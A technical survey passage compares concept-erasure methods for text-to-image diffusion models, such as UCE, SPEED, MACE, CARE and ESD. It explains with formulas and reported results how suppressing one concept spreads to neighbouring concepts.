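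Li and colleagues try to solve this by choosing the list more carefully. Their method, SPEED, first computes the edit that would remove the targets with no list at all. With the targets' embeddings as the columns of $C_1$ and the replacements' as the columns of $C_*$, this trial edit is

$$\Delta_{\text{erase}} = W_0\,(C_*C_1^\top - C_1C_1^\top)(C_1C_1^\top + I)^{-1}$$

The "prior shift" of a candidate $p$ is $\|\Delta_{\text{erase}}\,p\|^2$, or how far the trial edit would move it. SPEED keeps only the candidates whose shift is above the average. For a single target the formula reduces to

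$$\|r\|^2\,\frac{(c \cdot p)^2}{(\|c\|^2 + 1)^2}$$

so the ranking depends only on overlap with the target. With several targets, the measure also reflects how their shifts combine or cancel.

The trial edit runs without the protection list, so it can't show which concepts the list itself will expose. In the example, both unlisted neighbours have the same prior shift, but one later moves twice as far as the other.

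After filtering, SPEED adds variations of the remaining concepts. It varies each embedding only in the directions to which the key or value matrix responds least, so each variation produces nearly the same output as the original. Purely random variations would mostly be meaningless and would use up dimensions. SPEED filters the variations too. It also requires the outputs for the start token and the empty prompt to stay exactly the same, because image generation always uses both.

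Li and colleagues tested these steps by removing Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts, where lower means more thorough removal. It also gives the average FID between images made before and after the edit for Picasso, Monet, Gauguin and Caravaggio.

| Version | Van Gogh, CLIP score | Other artists, FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28.75 | – |
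| Null-space constraint alone | 27.20 | 50.43 |
| With fixed start token and empty prompt | 27.20 | 48.17 |
| With filtered list as well | 26.68 | 38.02 |
| With random variations as well | 26.30 | 32.62 |
| With directed variations instead | 26.29 | 29.35 |

Filtering made the largest difference, and it improved both removal and preservation. On the full list, the null-space constraint alone changed the other artists more than UCE did, whose results for the same four average 44.5. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because UCE also removed less of Van Gogh's style, with a CLIP score of 28.10. Still, it shows that a constraint that is exact in theory can do worse than a soft penalty when the list is long enough to force an approximation.

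With cartoon characters, SPEED's advantage over UCE was small when one target was removed and grew as more were removed. After Snoopy was removed, the FID for Pikachu was 16.81 with SPEED and 19.06 with UCE. After Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob were also removed, it was 21.40 with SPEED and 29.20 with UCE.

### Why listed concepts still change

Zhang and colleagues removed ten ImageNet classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time. Recognition of the other nine classes fell by 2.4 points on average, although by the researchers' reasoning those classes should not have been affected, because the edit was orthogonal to their embeddings.

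The main reason is that a concept's embedding varies with its position and context. If the listed embedding is $p$ and the one in the user's prompt is $p + d$, then

$$\Delta W(p + d) = \Delta W p + \Delta W d = \Delta W d$$

The edit leaves the listed embedding $p$ unchanged, but it acts on the difference between $p$ and the same neighbour's embedding in another prompt. In the three-dimensional example, suppose that other embedding is (0.8, 0.5, 0.33). Its cosine similarity to $p$ is 0.94, but it still receives 13% of the wanted change.

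Zhang and colleagues argue that it isn't feasible to constrain the edit for every position a word might occupy. Context makes the problem much larger, since the number of possible prompts has no practical limit. The end-of-text vector adds to the problem, since protecting only the vector for "church" doesn't protect the end-of-text vector of every prompt about churches. Zhang and colleagues suggest editing the embedding layer instead, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on its position or context.

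UCE has the same problem and also uses a regulariser. Its average loss in this experiment was 6.7 points, but the regulariser is unlikely to explain the gap. At a vector length of about 27, which Ding and colleagues found for a related CLIP vector, a regulariser of 1 would pass only about 0.3% of the intended change to the listed neighbour. With a short list, UCE and the null-space method should then compute almost the same edit.

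Much of the difference between UCE and double projections comes from two classes. When "cassette player" was removed, the other classes lost 20.8 points with UCE and 3.3 with double projections. When "church" was removed, they lost 15.1 and 6.1. Without these two removals, the average losses are 3.9 points with UCE and 1.8 with double projections. UCE edits only the last token, but this explains only part of the loss from removing "cassette player", so some other difference between the two set-ups probably contributed.

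For artists' styles, the methods performed nearly equally, with average losses of 1.1 points for UCE and 0.5 for double projections. Both experiments mostly test whether listed concepts survive, so they provide little information about unlisted neighbours.

### More forceful edits

UCE sometimes leaves part of the target in place, and researchers have developed stronger versions. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECE, which repeats the edit. In each round, RECE computes a new embedding that still produces the target and applies UCE to that embedding. The researchers used three rounds for unsafe content and one for artists' styles. The whole process takes about three seconds.

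In early tests this badly damaged images of unrelated concepts, so Gong and colleagues added a penalty on the length of each new embedding. They prove that an embedding of length zero would leave all other concepts unchanged. The single-target formula shows why. The edit is proportional to the embedding, so a very short embedding produces almost no edit. The penalty protects other concepts by weakening each round of removal, and it cannot protect one concept more than another.

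The extra rounds for "nudity" seem to do little damage on everyday COCO captions. The CLIP score was 30.95 with RECE and 31.26 with UCE, compared with 31.33 for the original model. FID against the original model's images was 2.82 with RECE and 1.82 with UCE. The damage to related concepts is larger. When Li and colleagues removed three cartoon characters, the FID for Hello Kitty was 52.06 with RECE and 38.15 with UCE. This agrees with the large losses that Wang and colleagues found among related animals.

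*Empty SPACE* takes another approach, for larger models. Stable Diffusion XL has 340 million parameters in its key and value matrices, compared with 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and UCE often fails to remove styles from it. The paper's explanation is that UCE's penalty spreads tiny changes over the whole matrix. Its own method, SPACE, therefore adds a penalty on the absolute size of every entry:

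$$\min_W\; \mathcal{L}(W) + \lambda \sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(W)$ is UCE's objective, including its list and regulariser. The new penalty drives many entries to exactly zero. It also rules out a one-step solution, so SPACE repeats a simple update, usually 1,000 times, which still takes less than two minutes. Each update moves the matrix towards a lower value of $\mathcal{L}$, then shrinks every entry by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero.

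In the resulting matrix, 80% to 90% of the entries are zero, which reduces storage by about 70%. But the penalty applies to the matrix itself, not to the change in it. Setting an original weight to zero is also an edit and can affect any prompt that depended on that weight.

The results for other artists fit this concern. After each method removed Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion XL, CLIP recognised the styles in the following percentages of images:

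| Style | Unedited | UCE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (target) | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| Monet | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| Picasso | 100 | 98 | 58 |
| Hokusai | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Warhol | 98 | 96 | 74 |

SPACE removed more of Van Gogh's style than UCE did, but it damaged Picasso's style more than the target. *Empty SPACE* still calls this the best trade-off between removal and preservation. All the percentages are even, which suggests that each is based on only about 50 images, but a fall from 100% to 58% is too large to be chance. When SPACE removed Van Gogh and Monet together, Picasso stayed at 92%, so the damage also varies a lot between edits.

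A test on nudity shows the trade-off more directly. Juggernaut XL, a model derived from Stable Diffusion XL, produced 78 images with exposed body parts before editing, 48 after editing with $\lambda = 0.025$, and 19 with $\lambda = 0.04$. On prompts unrelated to nudity, the same increase in $\lambda$ raised the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares sets of images much as FID does, from 0.004 to 0.011. UCE left 55 images with exposed body parts and also scored 0.004 on the unrelated prompts. Compared with UCE, moderate sparsity ($\lambda = 0.025$) therefore improved removal slightly with no measured increase in distance, while strong sparsity ($\lambda = 0.04$) improved it much more but visibly changed other images.

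### Many edits in one model

Gender stereotypes about professions provide a clear test of interference, because each profession is both a target and a neighbour of the others. Gandikota and colleagues edited 35 professions in one model, generated 250 images of each and measured the gender imbalance on the same scale as before, where 0 is an even split between men and women. The original model averaged 0.67. TIME reduced this to 0.44, TIME with a preservation list to 0.31, and UCE, which adjusts each profession step by step, to 0.22.

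Some professions became less balanced, which the averages don't show. Counselors were almost balanced in the original model, at 0.06, but rose to 0.74 with TIME and 0.40 with UCE. Clerks went from 0.10 to 0.40 with TIME, and to 0.76 when TIME had a preservation list. Either the other edits disturbed these professions or their own edits overshot. A preservation list lowers the average interference but can still make a particular profession much worse.

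Edits of different kinds seem to interfere less with each other. When Gandikota and colleagues combined the profession edits with the removal of artists and nudity in one model, the average imbalance rose only from 0.22 to 0.27.

They also tested how many artists UCE can remove. Each model divided 1,000 artists between removal and preservation, so removing more meant preserving fewer. On COCO captions the results were:

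| Artists removed | Artists preserved | CLIP score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.32 | – |
| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

The model still followed everyday captions fairly well after 100 artists were erased, but it failed badly after 500. LPIPS rose much earlier than the CLIP score fell, so the images were changing before their match to the captions declined. In 768 dimensions, 1,000 embeddings can't all be linearly independent, so generally no matrix can map all of them exactly to their target outputs.

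Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, also used UCE to remove 100 artists, but they listed only 100 others to keep. The CLIP score on COCO fell to 19.17, compared with the 30.08 that Gandikota and colleagues measured with 900 artists on the list. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a gap this large suggests that UCE needs a long list of concepts to keep when it removes many.

Lu and colleagues designed MACE for removals on this scale. It starts with a closed-form edit for the words around the target, because they can carry traces of it. The edit changes the key and value matrices so that these words produce the outputs they would produce if the prompt named a replacement for the target. MACE leaves the target word's output alone at this stage to avoid disturbing other concepts that use the same word. The objective has the same form as UCE's, and by default the preserved embeddings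 come from COCO captions.

MACE then trains a separate adapter for each target to reduce attention from the image regions that show the target to the target's name. Most of this training uses the later denoising steps, because the early steps set only a rough outline that could become any man called Bill. Changing the early steps to remove Bill Clinton could also damage images of Bill Murray.

Finally, MACE has to merge all the adapters into one matrix. A weighted average would apply part of every adapter to every prompt. MACE instead asks for a matrix that imitates each adapter only on its own target's prompts:

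$$\min_{W^*} \sum_i \sum_j \left\|W^*e_{ij} - (W' + \Delta W_i)\,e_{ij}\right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{p \in P}\|W^*p - W_0p\|^2$$

Here $W'$ is the matrix after the first step, $\Delta W_i$ is the adapter for target $i$, and $e_{ij}$ are the embeddings from prompts about that target. The last term preserves the original output for other text. This is again a least-squares problem, so it has a closed-form solution.

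Lu and colleagues measured what each part of MACE contributes when it removes 100 celebrities from a model. They used a face recogniser to check generated images of those celebrities and of 100 others whom the model should still be able to draw.

| Version | Removed people recognised | Other people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Closed-form first step only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
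| With adapters, averaged | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, closed-form merge | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| With focus on later steps as well | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The better merge nearly doubled the recognition of other people, although some of that gain came from weaker removal. Focusing on the later steps then improved both removal and the recognition of other people. Training adapters only for the value matrices was much more harmful than training them only for the key matrices. After 50 training steps, the recogniser identified 38.7% of the other people with value adapters and 80.5% with key adapters.

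Li and colleagues later compared the methods on a similar task. The table shows how often the recogniser identified people the model was meant to keep, and the CLIP score on COCO after 100 removals.

| Method | 10 removed | 50 removed | 100 removed | CLIP score, 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 31.9% | 20.9% | 13.49 |
| RECE | 67.4% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 12.09 |
| MACE | 87.7% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 24.80 |
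| SPEED | 89.1% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 26.22 |

The unedited model scored 89.7% and 26.53. SPEED took five seconds to remove 100 people, while MACE took about half an hour. Of the removed people, 5.9% were still recognisable with SPEED and 4.8% with MACE, compared with none with UCE. This difference is minor given that UCE's model could no longer follow ordinary captions.

These results cover at most 100 removals. MACE's balance between removal and preservation already worsened as the number of removed celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues expect this to limit the removal of thousands of concepts. A null-space method also has less room as the number of targets and preserved concepts grows, because they must share the same 768 dimensions.

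## How suppression spreads inside the denoising network

The overlap formula covers keys and values, but the generated image depends on how the rest of the denoising network uses them. Some layers that receive no text also help draw a concept, and edits to those layers spread differently.

### What a changed key or value does

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, "springer" and "lawn", and their scores at one patch of a half-finished image are 2 and 1. If the value of "springer" is (4, 0) and the value of "lawn" is (0, 4), the output's first number measures how much dog reaches the patch and its second measures how much grass does.

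| Edit to "springer" | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73%, 27% | (2.9, 1.1) |
| New key, which lowers the score to 0 | 27%, 73% | (1.1, 2.9) |
| New value, (1, 0) | 73%, 27% | (0.7, 1.1) |

Both edits leave less dog in the patch, but only the key edit changes the grass, which now counts 2.7 times as much. In general, if the target token had weight $a$ at a patch and its score falls by $\delta$, every other token's weight there grows by the factor

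$$\frac{1}{1 - a + a\,e^{-\delta}}$$

A key edit multiplies the other tokens' attention weights by at most $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the target's weight before the edit. This limit is 3.7 when the target had 73% of the weight and 1.05 when it had 5%, so the edit disturbs the rest of the prompt mostly in patches where the target had most of the weight.

A value edit doesn't affect other tokens within its own layer, but it changes the layer's output and therefore the image features. Later layers compute their queries from those features, so their attention weights change too. Key edits change the attention weights directly. *SPARE* (2026), which trained Stable Diffusion to draw a garbage truck for "gas pump", found a different attention map for "gas pump" at the first denoising step, when the image is still noise. The paper takes this as a sign that the modified cross-attention causes the change.

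Spillover also affects keys and values differently. If an edit moved every key in a prompt by the same vector, all the scores at a patch would change by the same amount, and the softmax weights would stay the same. If an edit moved every value by the same vector, the attention output would move by that vector too, because the weights add up to one. Since text embeddings share a large common component, part of any edit to $W_k$ should cancel out in the softmax, while the corresponding part of an edit to $W_v$ should reach the output.

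The last step before the image is guidance. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the image $x$ twice, with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x, \varnothing) + \alpha\left[\epsilon(x, c) - \epsilon(x, \varnothing)\right]$$

At $\alpha = 7.5$, a common setting, guidance multiplies a change to the prompted prediction alone by 7.5 and a change to the empty-prompt prediction alone by −6.5. The change to the empty-prompt prediction affects every image the model makes.

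### Editing keys alone or values alone

Methods differ in which matrices they edit. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) applies UCE to keys and values, but RECE only to values. The clearest test of this choice is in *STAGE* (Dziekan, Spurek and Malarz, 2026), which removed 15 concepts from TRELLIS, a model that generates three-dimensional objects from text. TRELLIS also receives CLIP-encoded prompts through cross-attention, but it builds a rough structure before adding the appearance.

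The paper compares three closed-form methods: UCE, its own method STAGE, and OCE, which rotates a matrix's outputs instead of solving a least-squares problem. It scores them from 0 to 100, and a score is high only if the target concept disappears and the other concepts survive.

| Method | Keys only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 3.9 | 26.5 | 37.2 |
| OCE | 7.4 | 36.9 | 37.6 |
| STAGE | 5.2 | 50.7 | 60.1 |

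Editing only the keys removed almost nothing. This fits with the toy example, where the key edit left some dog in the patch, and with the argument that shared shifts cancel in softmax. Editing the keys along with the values, rather than the values alone, helped UCE and STAGE by about ten points each.

The result may not carry over to image models. The original version of OCE, built for images, edits the keys, so key edits can presumably remove concepts in image models. The scores in the table also come from default settings, which might suit values better than keys. The closest evidence from Stable Diffusion is MACE's celebrity test, where value adapters harmed other people's faces much more than key adapters did. Both experiments suggest that values have a stronger effect than keys, on the target concept in the first experiment and on its neighbours in MACE's test.

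Dziekan and colleagues also found that an edit has to reach the part of the model that helps produce the target. When STAGE edited only the appearance stage, it scored 0.0 on shapes and 2.7 on objects, compared with 77.7 and 66.7 when it edited only the structural stage. For materials such as wood, the appearance stage mattered more. Editing a stage that does little to produce the target can still damage other concepts. Errors in the structure also carry over into the appearance.

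### Directions that related concepts share

Each cross-attention layer consists of several smaller attention operations, called heads, that run in parallel. Every head also has an output matrix, $W_O$, which turns the weighted values into a change in the image features. Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, multiply the two matrices together and call the result the output-value circuit. It stays the same throughout generation, while the attention weights vary with the image. They then split it into separate components:

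$$W_O W_v = \sum_i \sigma_i\, b_i\, a_i^\top$$

Each $a_i$ is a direction in the space of text embeddings, $b_i$ is the direction that $a_i$ produces in the image features, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link between them. An embedding $p$ contributes $\sigma_i (a_i \cdot p)\, b_i$ through component $i$.

To find the components for Van Gogh, they compared prompts such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style" and ranked all components by how much their contribution changed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, deleting the top 15% to 20% of components removed a concept from the images. Deleting more than 30% could harm overall image quality.

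The components mostly differed between concepts, but those for Van Gogh and Monet partly overlapped. Deleting a shared component also removes what Monet's embedding contributes through it, so some damage to Monet-style images seems unavoidable with this method. Bae and colleagues checked general quality with 1,000 COCO captions, a test that would hardly reveal a small decline in those images.

They also generated images from the selected components alone. The artist components produced patterns of style without a scene. The nudity components produced complete human figures in their surroundings, which suggests that they also help to draw people in general. Without the nudity components, the model drew clothed people in some images, as a developer would want, but in others it drew empty scenes, losing the person as well as the nudity. The words closest to these components were mostly explicit,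 but they included some neighbouring words.

Because $W_v$ amplifies some directions more than others, two concepts can have values that are much more similar than their text embeddings. Suppose the text embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which have a cosine similarity of 0.28. If $W_v$ triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the values are (2.4, 0.6) and (2.4, −0.6), with a similarity of 0.88. This could be one reason closeness in CLIP predicts damage only roughly.

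### Removing a direction from the values

Some methods work directly on the values. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, chose values because these mainly control what appears in an image. Their method, AdaVD, leaves the weights unchanged. During generation, it computes the target's value $t$ and removes the part of each prompt token's value $v$ that points the same way:

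$$v' = v - g\,\frac{t \cdot v}{t \cdot t}\,t$$

The gate $g$ rises with the cosine similarity of $t$ and $v$. AdaVD uses it because removing the full component sometimes took too much from other concepts. If $g$ were always 1, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.88 would lose a component 88% as long as its value vector. The gate protects tokens that have little to do with the target, but it is almost as high for a close neighbour as for the target itself.

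Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that the direction itself is at fault. The value of "Bruce Lee" contains features that belong to him and features that all faces share, and AdaVD removes both. Their method, CARE, takes a small set of concepts to retain, six by default, with values $b_1$ to $b_M$, and computes a new direction:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m b_m^\top + \gamma I, \qquad d = \Sigma^{-1}t$$

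The CARE paper calls $\Sigma$ a covariance, although the formula doesn't subtract the mean. Multiplying $t$ by the inverse of $\Sigma$ shrinks the parts of $t$ along directions in which the retained values are large. CARE then applies AdaVD's update with $d$ in place of $t$, while the gate still compares $v$ with $t$. As $\gamma$ grows, the direction of $d$ approaches that of $t$, and with a very large $\gamma$ CARE is the same as AdaVD.

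As a two-dimensional example, let the target's value be (0.8, 0.6), let all retained concepts have the value (1, 0), and set $\gamma$ to 0.2. Then $\Sigma$ has 1.2 and 0.2 on its diagonal, and $d$ is (0.67, 3). The table shows the length of the component that each method removes from a value of length 1 when the gate is fully open.

| Value | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Target (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
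| Retained (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Not retained (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

CARE spares the retained concept and slightly weakens the removal of the target. But it removes almost everything from the last concept, which is exactly as similar to the target as the retained one is. The gate can't prevent this because it depends only on similarity to the target. A null-space constraint can expose unlisted neighbours in the same way.

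In the experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE usually suppressed the target concept more than AdaVD did and changed other concepts less. After Bruce Lee was removed, the CLIP score for his name was 18.42 with CARE and 20.67 with AdaVD, down from 30.77 in the unedited model. The FID for Tom Cruise was 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD. CARE also changed all five other tested concepts less than AdaVD did when removing Snoopy. But it changed Anne Hathaway slightly more when removing Melania Trump, and when Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were removed together, Mickey's CLIP score was higher with CARE (22.55) than with AdaVD (19.93).

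The results depend heavily on $\gamma$. For Bruce Lee, removal failed at $\gamma = 0.10$, with a CLIP score of 30.01, but at 0.20 the score fell to 17.19. The choice of retained concepts also matters. When Upman and colleagues retained concepts closely related to the target, the score rose to 22.88, probably because protecting those concepts also protected the target. This doesn't explain why the FID for Tom Cruise also worsened, from 6.53 to 9.98.

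### Finding the target in activations

AdaVD and CARE still take the target from the wording of a prompt, which causes trouble when users describe the concept in other words. According to the abstract of *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, closed-form edits that start from a few short prompts naming the target consistently miss paraphrases that don't name it. A later version of the paper, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models* (Moon, Jun and colleagues, 2026), calls its solution CASE.

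CASE describes a concept by its activations, meaning the outputs of the cross-attention layers while the model generates an image. These depend on the image so far as well as on the prompt. CASE proceeds in four steps:

- It runs six short prompts, such as "a photo of Pikachu", from ten random starting noises each, for ten denoising steps.
- In every cross-attention layer, it averages the output over all image locations, which gives 600 vectors per layer.
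- It finds the directions that account for 95% of the variation in these vectors. Let $P_F$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto them.
- It does the same for the concepts to keep, which gives $P_R$.

It then multiplies $W_k$ and $W_v$ in each layer by

$$E = I - P_F(I - P_R)$$

$I - P_R$ maps anything within the retained directions to zero, so suppression leaves it unchanged. Only the part outside those directions can lose its component along the target's directions.

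If the attention weights stay the same, multiplying every value by $E$ multiplies the attention output by $E$. This reasoning doesn't extend to the keys, which have their own coordinates. A direction that represents "Pikachu" in the outputs has no particular meaning in the keys, so multiplying the keys by $E$ may disturb attention needlessly.

To test the idea, Moon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the target's short prompts from those of the retained concepts, then gave it more natural prompts about the target. It recognised 12% of them from text embeddings and 64% from activations, even when both versions used just six vectors.

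The edits themselves showed a similar gap. The next table averages results across artists' styles, cartoon characters and celebrities. The corresponding figures for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 are about 73% and 64%.

| Version | Target recognised | Retained concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings instead of activations | 39.2% | 61.3% |
| One denoising step | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| One starting noise per prompt | 8.8% | 53.1% |
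| Full method | 13.9% | 60.6% |

Using activations removed far more of the target concept, with almost no harm to the retained concepts. One denoising step wasn't enough to find the concept. With a single starting noise, the edit also removed features that happened to appear in those images, which may be why other concepts were degraded more.

However, the test covers the same nine concepts per category that CASE used to build $P_R$, so the retained column doesn't measure the effect on unlisted neighbours. The nudity results give some idea of that effect, because CASE had no retained concepts there. Recognition of nearby concepts fell from 60.9% to 40.2%. Moon and colleagues report that without a list of concepts to retain, the edit removes a broad region of meaning instead of just the target. A good list matters more for an edit that catches more paraphrases than for a narrow one.

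### Where attention goes after an edit

In an unedited model, the attention for an object's name is usually concentrated where that object appears, and it spreads across the image if the object is missing. Saha and colleagues found the reverse in models edited to remove an object. The attention for "horse" stayed concentrated when the edit succeeded and no horse appeared, but it scattered over the background and other irrelevant regions when the model still drew one.

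In a comparison of six methods, how often the target still appeared correlated strongly with how widely its attention spread. RECE had low values for both, while the attention maps for UCE and SPM (a method that uses small adapters) showed more attention on the background.

Scattered attention may not be what makes removal fail, and a comparison of six methods can't establish the cause. A successful edit may shift the word's attention to a new object. In *SPARE*, the attention for "gas pump" gradually moved to the pixels of the garbage truck, which would count as concentrated. When removal fails, other vectors, such as the end-of-text vector, may still carry information about the horse, so the model can draw it with little input from the word itself.

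Attention maps also show how a removed object's attributes can move to another object. Saha and colleagues used prompts that name two objects, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", after removing one of the objects from the model. When they removed "bench", the attention for "wooden" moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

In the unedited model, CLIP found the attribute on the wrong object in 35.0% of images. After removal, the figure ranged from 52.1% with UCE to 61.1% with SPM across the six methods. Removal weakened the noun but left the adjective in the prompt, leaving only one obvious object for it to describe. The text encoder probably contributes too, because the preserved object comes last in these prompts and its vector already contains traces of "wooden". Removing a concept can therefore distort an unrelated one in the same prompt.

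### Training the network instead of solving for an edit

ESD spreads suppression in another way, because it trains the network. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the images they want to make less likely:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The more an image $x$ looks like the target $c$ to the original model, the more its probability falls, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. Expressed in terms of noise predictions, this leads to the loss

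$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x, c) - \left(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x, \varnothing)\right]\right)\right\|^2$$

The term in square brackets is what the word "springer" adds to the original model's prediction. Guidance normally adds more of this term, whereas ESD subtracts it. With $\eta = 1$, the edited model learns to shift its prediction away from a springer by as much as the original shifted it towards one. Training takes 1,000 steps. It needs no image collection because the model being edited generates the partly denoised images of springers used in training.

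The loss contains only the target and the empty prompt. As Xue and colleagues point out, it does not account for any other concept, related or unrelated. The only limit on spillover is that training stops after a fixed number of steps.

ESD-x, one of the two main versions of ESD, trains only the cross-attention layers. Text overlap should still matter in this version, for the same reason as in a closed-form edit. For a token with embedding $c$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_v$ has the form $h\,c^\top$, where $h$ is the gradient with respect to the token's value. Plain gradient descent adds up multiples of such terms, and each term shifts the value of another embedding $p$ in proportion to $c \cdot p$. ESD uses the Adam optimizer, which rescales each matrix entry separately, so the relation is only approximate.

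The gradient also includes every other token in the training prompt, including the start token, which all prompts share. A closed-form edit aimed at one word affects the start token only to the extent that their embeddings overlap. This difference may help explain why using ESD to erase springers can damage classes as unrelated as parachutes. Cross-attention also has a matrix that computes queries from the image, and changing it affects all prompts too.

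ESD-u trains all the layers except cross-attention. These layers receive no text, and they include self-attention, in which different parts of the image exchange information. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only in that picture, while self-attention helped to draw it in both.

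This is why ESD-u can suppress a concept that the prompt never mentions. A prompt can lead to nudity without naming it, and once a naked body starts to form in the half-finished image, the image layers help complete it. Changing those layers interrupts this process regardless of the prompt's wording, but it also affects other pictures with similar features. When ESD-u removed Van Gogh, it also removed aspects of his style from many other artists' pictures, while ESD-x left them nearly unchanged. With ESD-u, spillover should therefore depend more on how similar the pictures are than on how similar the words are.

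A stronger setting of $\eta$ makes this worse. Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity with ESD-u and measured how well a classifier recognised ten unrelated kinds of object:

| η | Nudity removed | Loss in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last four points of removal more than doubled the damage.

Researchers disagree about whether removing nudity requires changes outside cross-attention. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) trained only the cross-attention layers, as ESD-x does, but used a different loss and produced much less nudity. It suggests that ESD-x does poorly because its loss pushes the model away from the target concept, rather than because it trains the wrong layers. If so, developers could remove nudity without the wider side effects of ESD-u.

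Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between steering generation away from a concept and removing the model's ability to draw it, which makes its images unlikely under any guidance. They place both versions of ESD in the steering group, since the edited models draw varied things in place of the target. Methods in the other group tend to produce one nearby substitute, and they did more harm to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the target less likely, left unrelated concepts recognisable in 52.2% of images, compared with 71.3% for ESD-x and 70.4% for ESD-u. The two ESD figures are close, so the large difference that Gandikota and colleagues saw between the versions may apply mainly to concepts that look alike, such as painting styles.

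## Edits placed in the text encoder

An edit to the text encoder changes the embeddings that the denoising network receives, but not the network itself. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, all 16 cross-attention layers receive the same embeddings at every denoising step, so one altered vector changes keys and values throughout the network. Any other model that uses the edited encoder also receives the altered vector.

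The encoder runs once per prompt and never receives the image, so an edit there can't target particular regions or later denoising steps the way MACE can. But an encoder edit could be more selective among concepts than TIME, in which overlap alone determines how far each neighbouring concept moves. Because the encoder is nonlinear, an edit inside it could in principle move "springer" a long way and "Clumber spaniel" hardly at all.

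### The embedding layer

The embedding layer is a table of one vector per token, and the encoder looks up these vectors before it adds position or context. Zhang and colleagues argue that editing this layer can therefore preserve listed concepts exactly, which their edits to $W_k$ and $W_v$ did not do.

Let $e$ be a token's vector from the table and $q$ the vector for its position. A null-space constraint guarantees that $\Delta W e = 0$, and the encoder adds $q$ only after the edit:

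$$(W + \Delta W)e + q = We + q$$

If a token's embedding was not edited, the rest of the encoder receives the same vector for it as before, wherever the token appears in the prompt. Nothing after the embedding layer has changed, so a prompt made up entirely of unedited tokens should produce the same image from the same starting noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on FLUX by removing ten ImageNet classes one at a time. Recognition of the other nine fell by 0.6 points on average with double projections and by 2.2 with UCE. Both losses were much smaller than with key and value edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4. However, the two tests used different models as well as editing different layers, so editing the embedding layer may not account for the whole difference.

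In the paper's text, UCE's loss on FLUX is 23.9%, but in its results table that number is the share of target images that remained recognisable. With double projections, the share was only 1.0%. UCE left 76% of golf balls, 73% of gas pumps and 63% of churches recognisable. UCE's published code edits only the last word of each name, which could again explain the result for golf balls but not for churches, since "church" is a single word.

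Building the replacement from several safe concepts helped slightly. With "factory" alone, double projections left 12% of churches recognisable, and the other classes lost 0.3 points. With "tower" and "factory" together, these figures fell to 3% and 0.1 points.

Preservation still wasn't exact. If every token in the other classes' prompts had kept its vector, the images would have been identical and LPIPS would have been 0. Instead, LPIPS averaged 0.058 with double projections and 0.118 with UCE, possibly because the prompts also contain ordinary words, such as "image", that may not have been on the list.

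Zhang and colleagues' formula for editing the embedding layer multiplies token vectors by a matrix, so it also changes an unlisted token's vector if that vector overlaps with the target's. A developer could avoid this by overwriting only the target's row in the embedding table.

### One vector for every meaning

Preserving other tokens exactly does not guarantee that other concepts are preserved. The embedding layer has one vector for "crane", whether the prompt is about a bird or a machine, so removing the machine changes the bird just as much. Adding "crane" to the preservation list would block the removal.

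Editing a token also affects other names that contain it. To remove "garbage truck", a developer can change "truck", which also changes fire trucks, or "garbage", which also changes garbage cans. For people, the usual solution is to edit only the surname, but this is less precise in the embedding layer, which has the same vector for "Clinton" whichever person is meant.

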